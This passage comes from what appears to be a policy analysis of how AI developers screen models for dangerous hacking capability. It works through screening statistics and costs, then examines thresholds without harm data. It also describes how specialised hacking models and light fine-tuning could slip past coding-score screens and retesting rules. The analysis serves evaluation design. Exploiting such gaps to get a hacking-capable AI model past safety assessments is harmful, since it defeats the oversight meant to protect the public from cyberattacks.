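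A fixed baseline would prevent that drift. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds have no baseline year. Choosing one would be harder for hacking because defences change too, so help that would have been dangerous against 2021 software may be useless against patched systems today.

### What a screen catches and misses

An imperfect coding score can still help in deciding which models to test. Suppose companies release 200 models, 20 of which are above a cyber threshold, and a coding screen flags 19 of those 20 (95% sensitivity) and clears 126 of the other 180 (70% specificity).

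| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 54 | 73 |
| Cleared | 1 | 126 | 127 |

The screen flags 19 of the 20 dangerous models. It also raises 54 false alarms, so only 26% of the flagged models are above the threshold. That error rate is acceptable when a flag only leads to further testing, because testers examine 73 models instead of 200 and fewer than 1% of the models they skip are dangerous.

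The same screen would be a poor rule for deciding which models to release. It would block 54 harmless models, almost three for every dangerous one, and defenders could not use them either. It would also allow the release of one dangerous model with no further check.

Whether the screen is worth using depends on how much harm the missed model would cause. Suppose a full assessment costs $200,000 and is always right, while the screen costs $1,000. Assessing all 200 models would cost $40 million. Screening them and then assessing the 73 flagged ones would cost $14.8 million. The screen saves about $25 million but misses one dangerous model, so it is worth using only if that model would cause less than $25 million in harm. Taking that risk may be reasonable for a model that its developer can withdraw, but it is much riskier for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

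The screen becomes less useful as models improve and more of them cross the threshold. If 100 of the 200 models were above it, the same screen would miss five, and about 7% of the models it cleared would be dangerous. Companies would also skip fewer direct tests, because the screen would flag 125 models. They should therefore switch to testing every model directly once dangerous models become common, even if the screen worked well while they were rare.

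### How a model trained for hacking could slip through

Misses are unlikely to be random, although the example assumes they are. The model most likely to be missed is one with modest coding scores and extra training in hacking. The small security models in the CyberPal 2.0 family come close to this description.

Suppose five of the 20 dangerous models are specialists of this kind, and the coding screen misses them all. If it catches 95% of the other 15, it finds about 14 of the 20 and misses six. The screen then saves only about $4 million for each dangerous model missed. A company that had measured the screen's sensitivity on general-purpose models would still believe it was 95%.

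A model that passed Microsoft's first screen as harmless could become capable of hacking through fine-tuning, meaning further training for some purpose, without triggering either of the company's rules for retesting. Microsoft repeats the general benchmarks only if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and specialized training usually takes far less. It would repeat a deeper assessment after fine-tuning that might affect hacking ability, but only if the model has already had one.

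Asking developers what they trained a model on would be a simple safeguard. METR's template includes this question for biology, and a model with special training on biological data loses its exemption regardless of its scores. The template has no equivalent question for hacking. Its hacking benchmark would catch some models specialized in hacking, but a developer who chose eyeballvul could miss a model that is good at writing exploits and only average at finding flaws. Developers should be able to answer the question. Reflection, for example, reports that it removed exploit collections and malware source code from Beam's training data.

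A company's safety framework doesn't cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it for hacking. The developer can only check for this risk before release by training a copy of the model for hacking itself and testing the result. Meta says it intends to explore such tests.

### Whether thresholds need data on harm

One defence of the current thresholds is that they need only rank models cautiously. A company has to choose its precautions before release, because data on attacks would come only after the damage. To decide that Astra needs stricter safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI has to know only which is more dangerous, not how many attacks either would cause. A company that is unsure can assume the worse case, as OpenAI did when it began to treat every new model as potentially High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that when a model runs on the company's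 own servers, small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, in time for the company to withdraw the model.

The opposing view is that a threshold without data on harm is arbitrary. Jackson and colleagues argue that many thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence, and their examples show how much the choice of threshold can matter. In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Magic's threshold is a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure.

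Suppose the twofold threshold in OpenAI's draft and the tenfold threshold in Magic's policy measured the same thing, and five models made attackers 1.5, 3, 5, 8 and 12 times as productive. The companies would rank the models identically, but four would exceed OpenAI's threshold and only one would exceed Magic's. The incident statistics give no reason to prefer the twofold threshold to the tenfold one.

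An arbitrary but cautious coding-score threshold is good enough if crossing it only triggers extra testing, and requiring data about attacks would delay those tests. Companies should have some evidence about harm before deciding whether to release a model, even if it comes from controlled trials and a few well-documented cases.

Cautious ranking also works only if the ranking is right. Coding scores can separate a leading model from one that is years behind, but they are less reliable for comparing leading models with each other. OpenAI's coding figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have given a company little reason to treat the two differently. There is a better case for ranking leading models by their hacking scores.

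Without waiting for attacks, companies could estimate how many dangerous models their screens miss by giving the full assessment to a random sample of the models that the screens cleared. In the example, a check of 20 of the 127 cleared models would have only a 16% chance of including the dangerous one, so a clean result would prove little at first. But evidence would accumulate each year, especially if several companies pooled their results. The checks would also be most likely to find a missed model when the screen was missing many, as it would if specialized hacking models became common.
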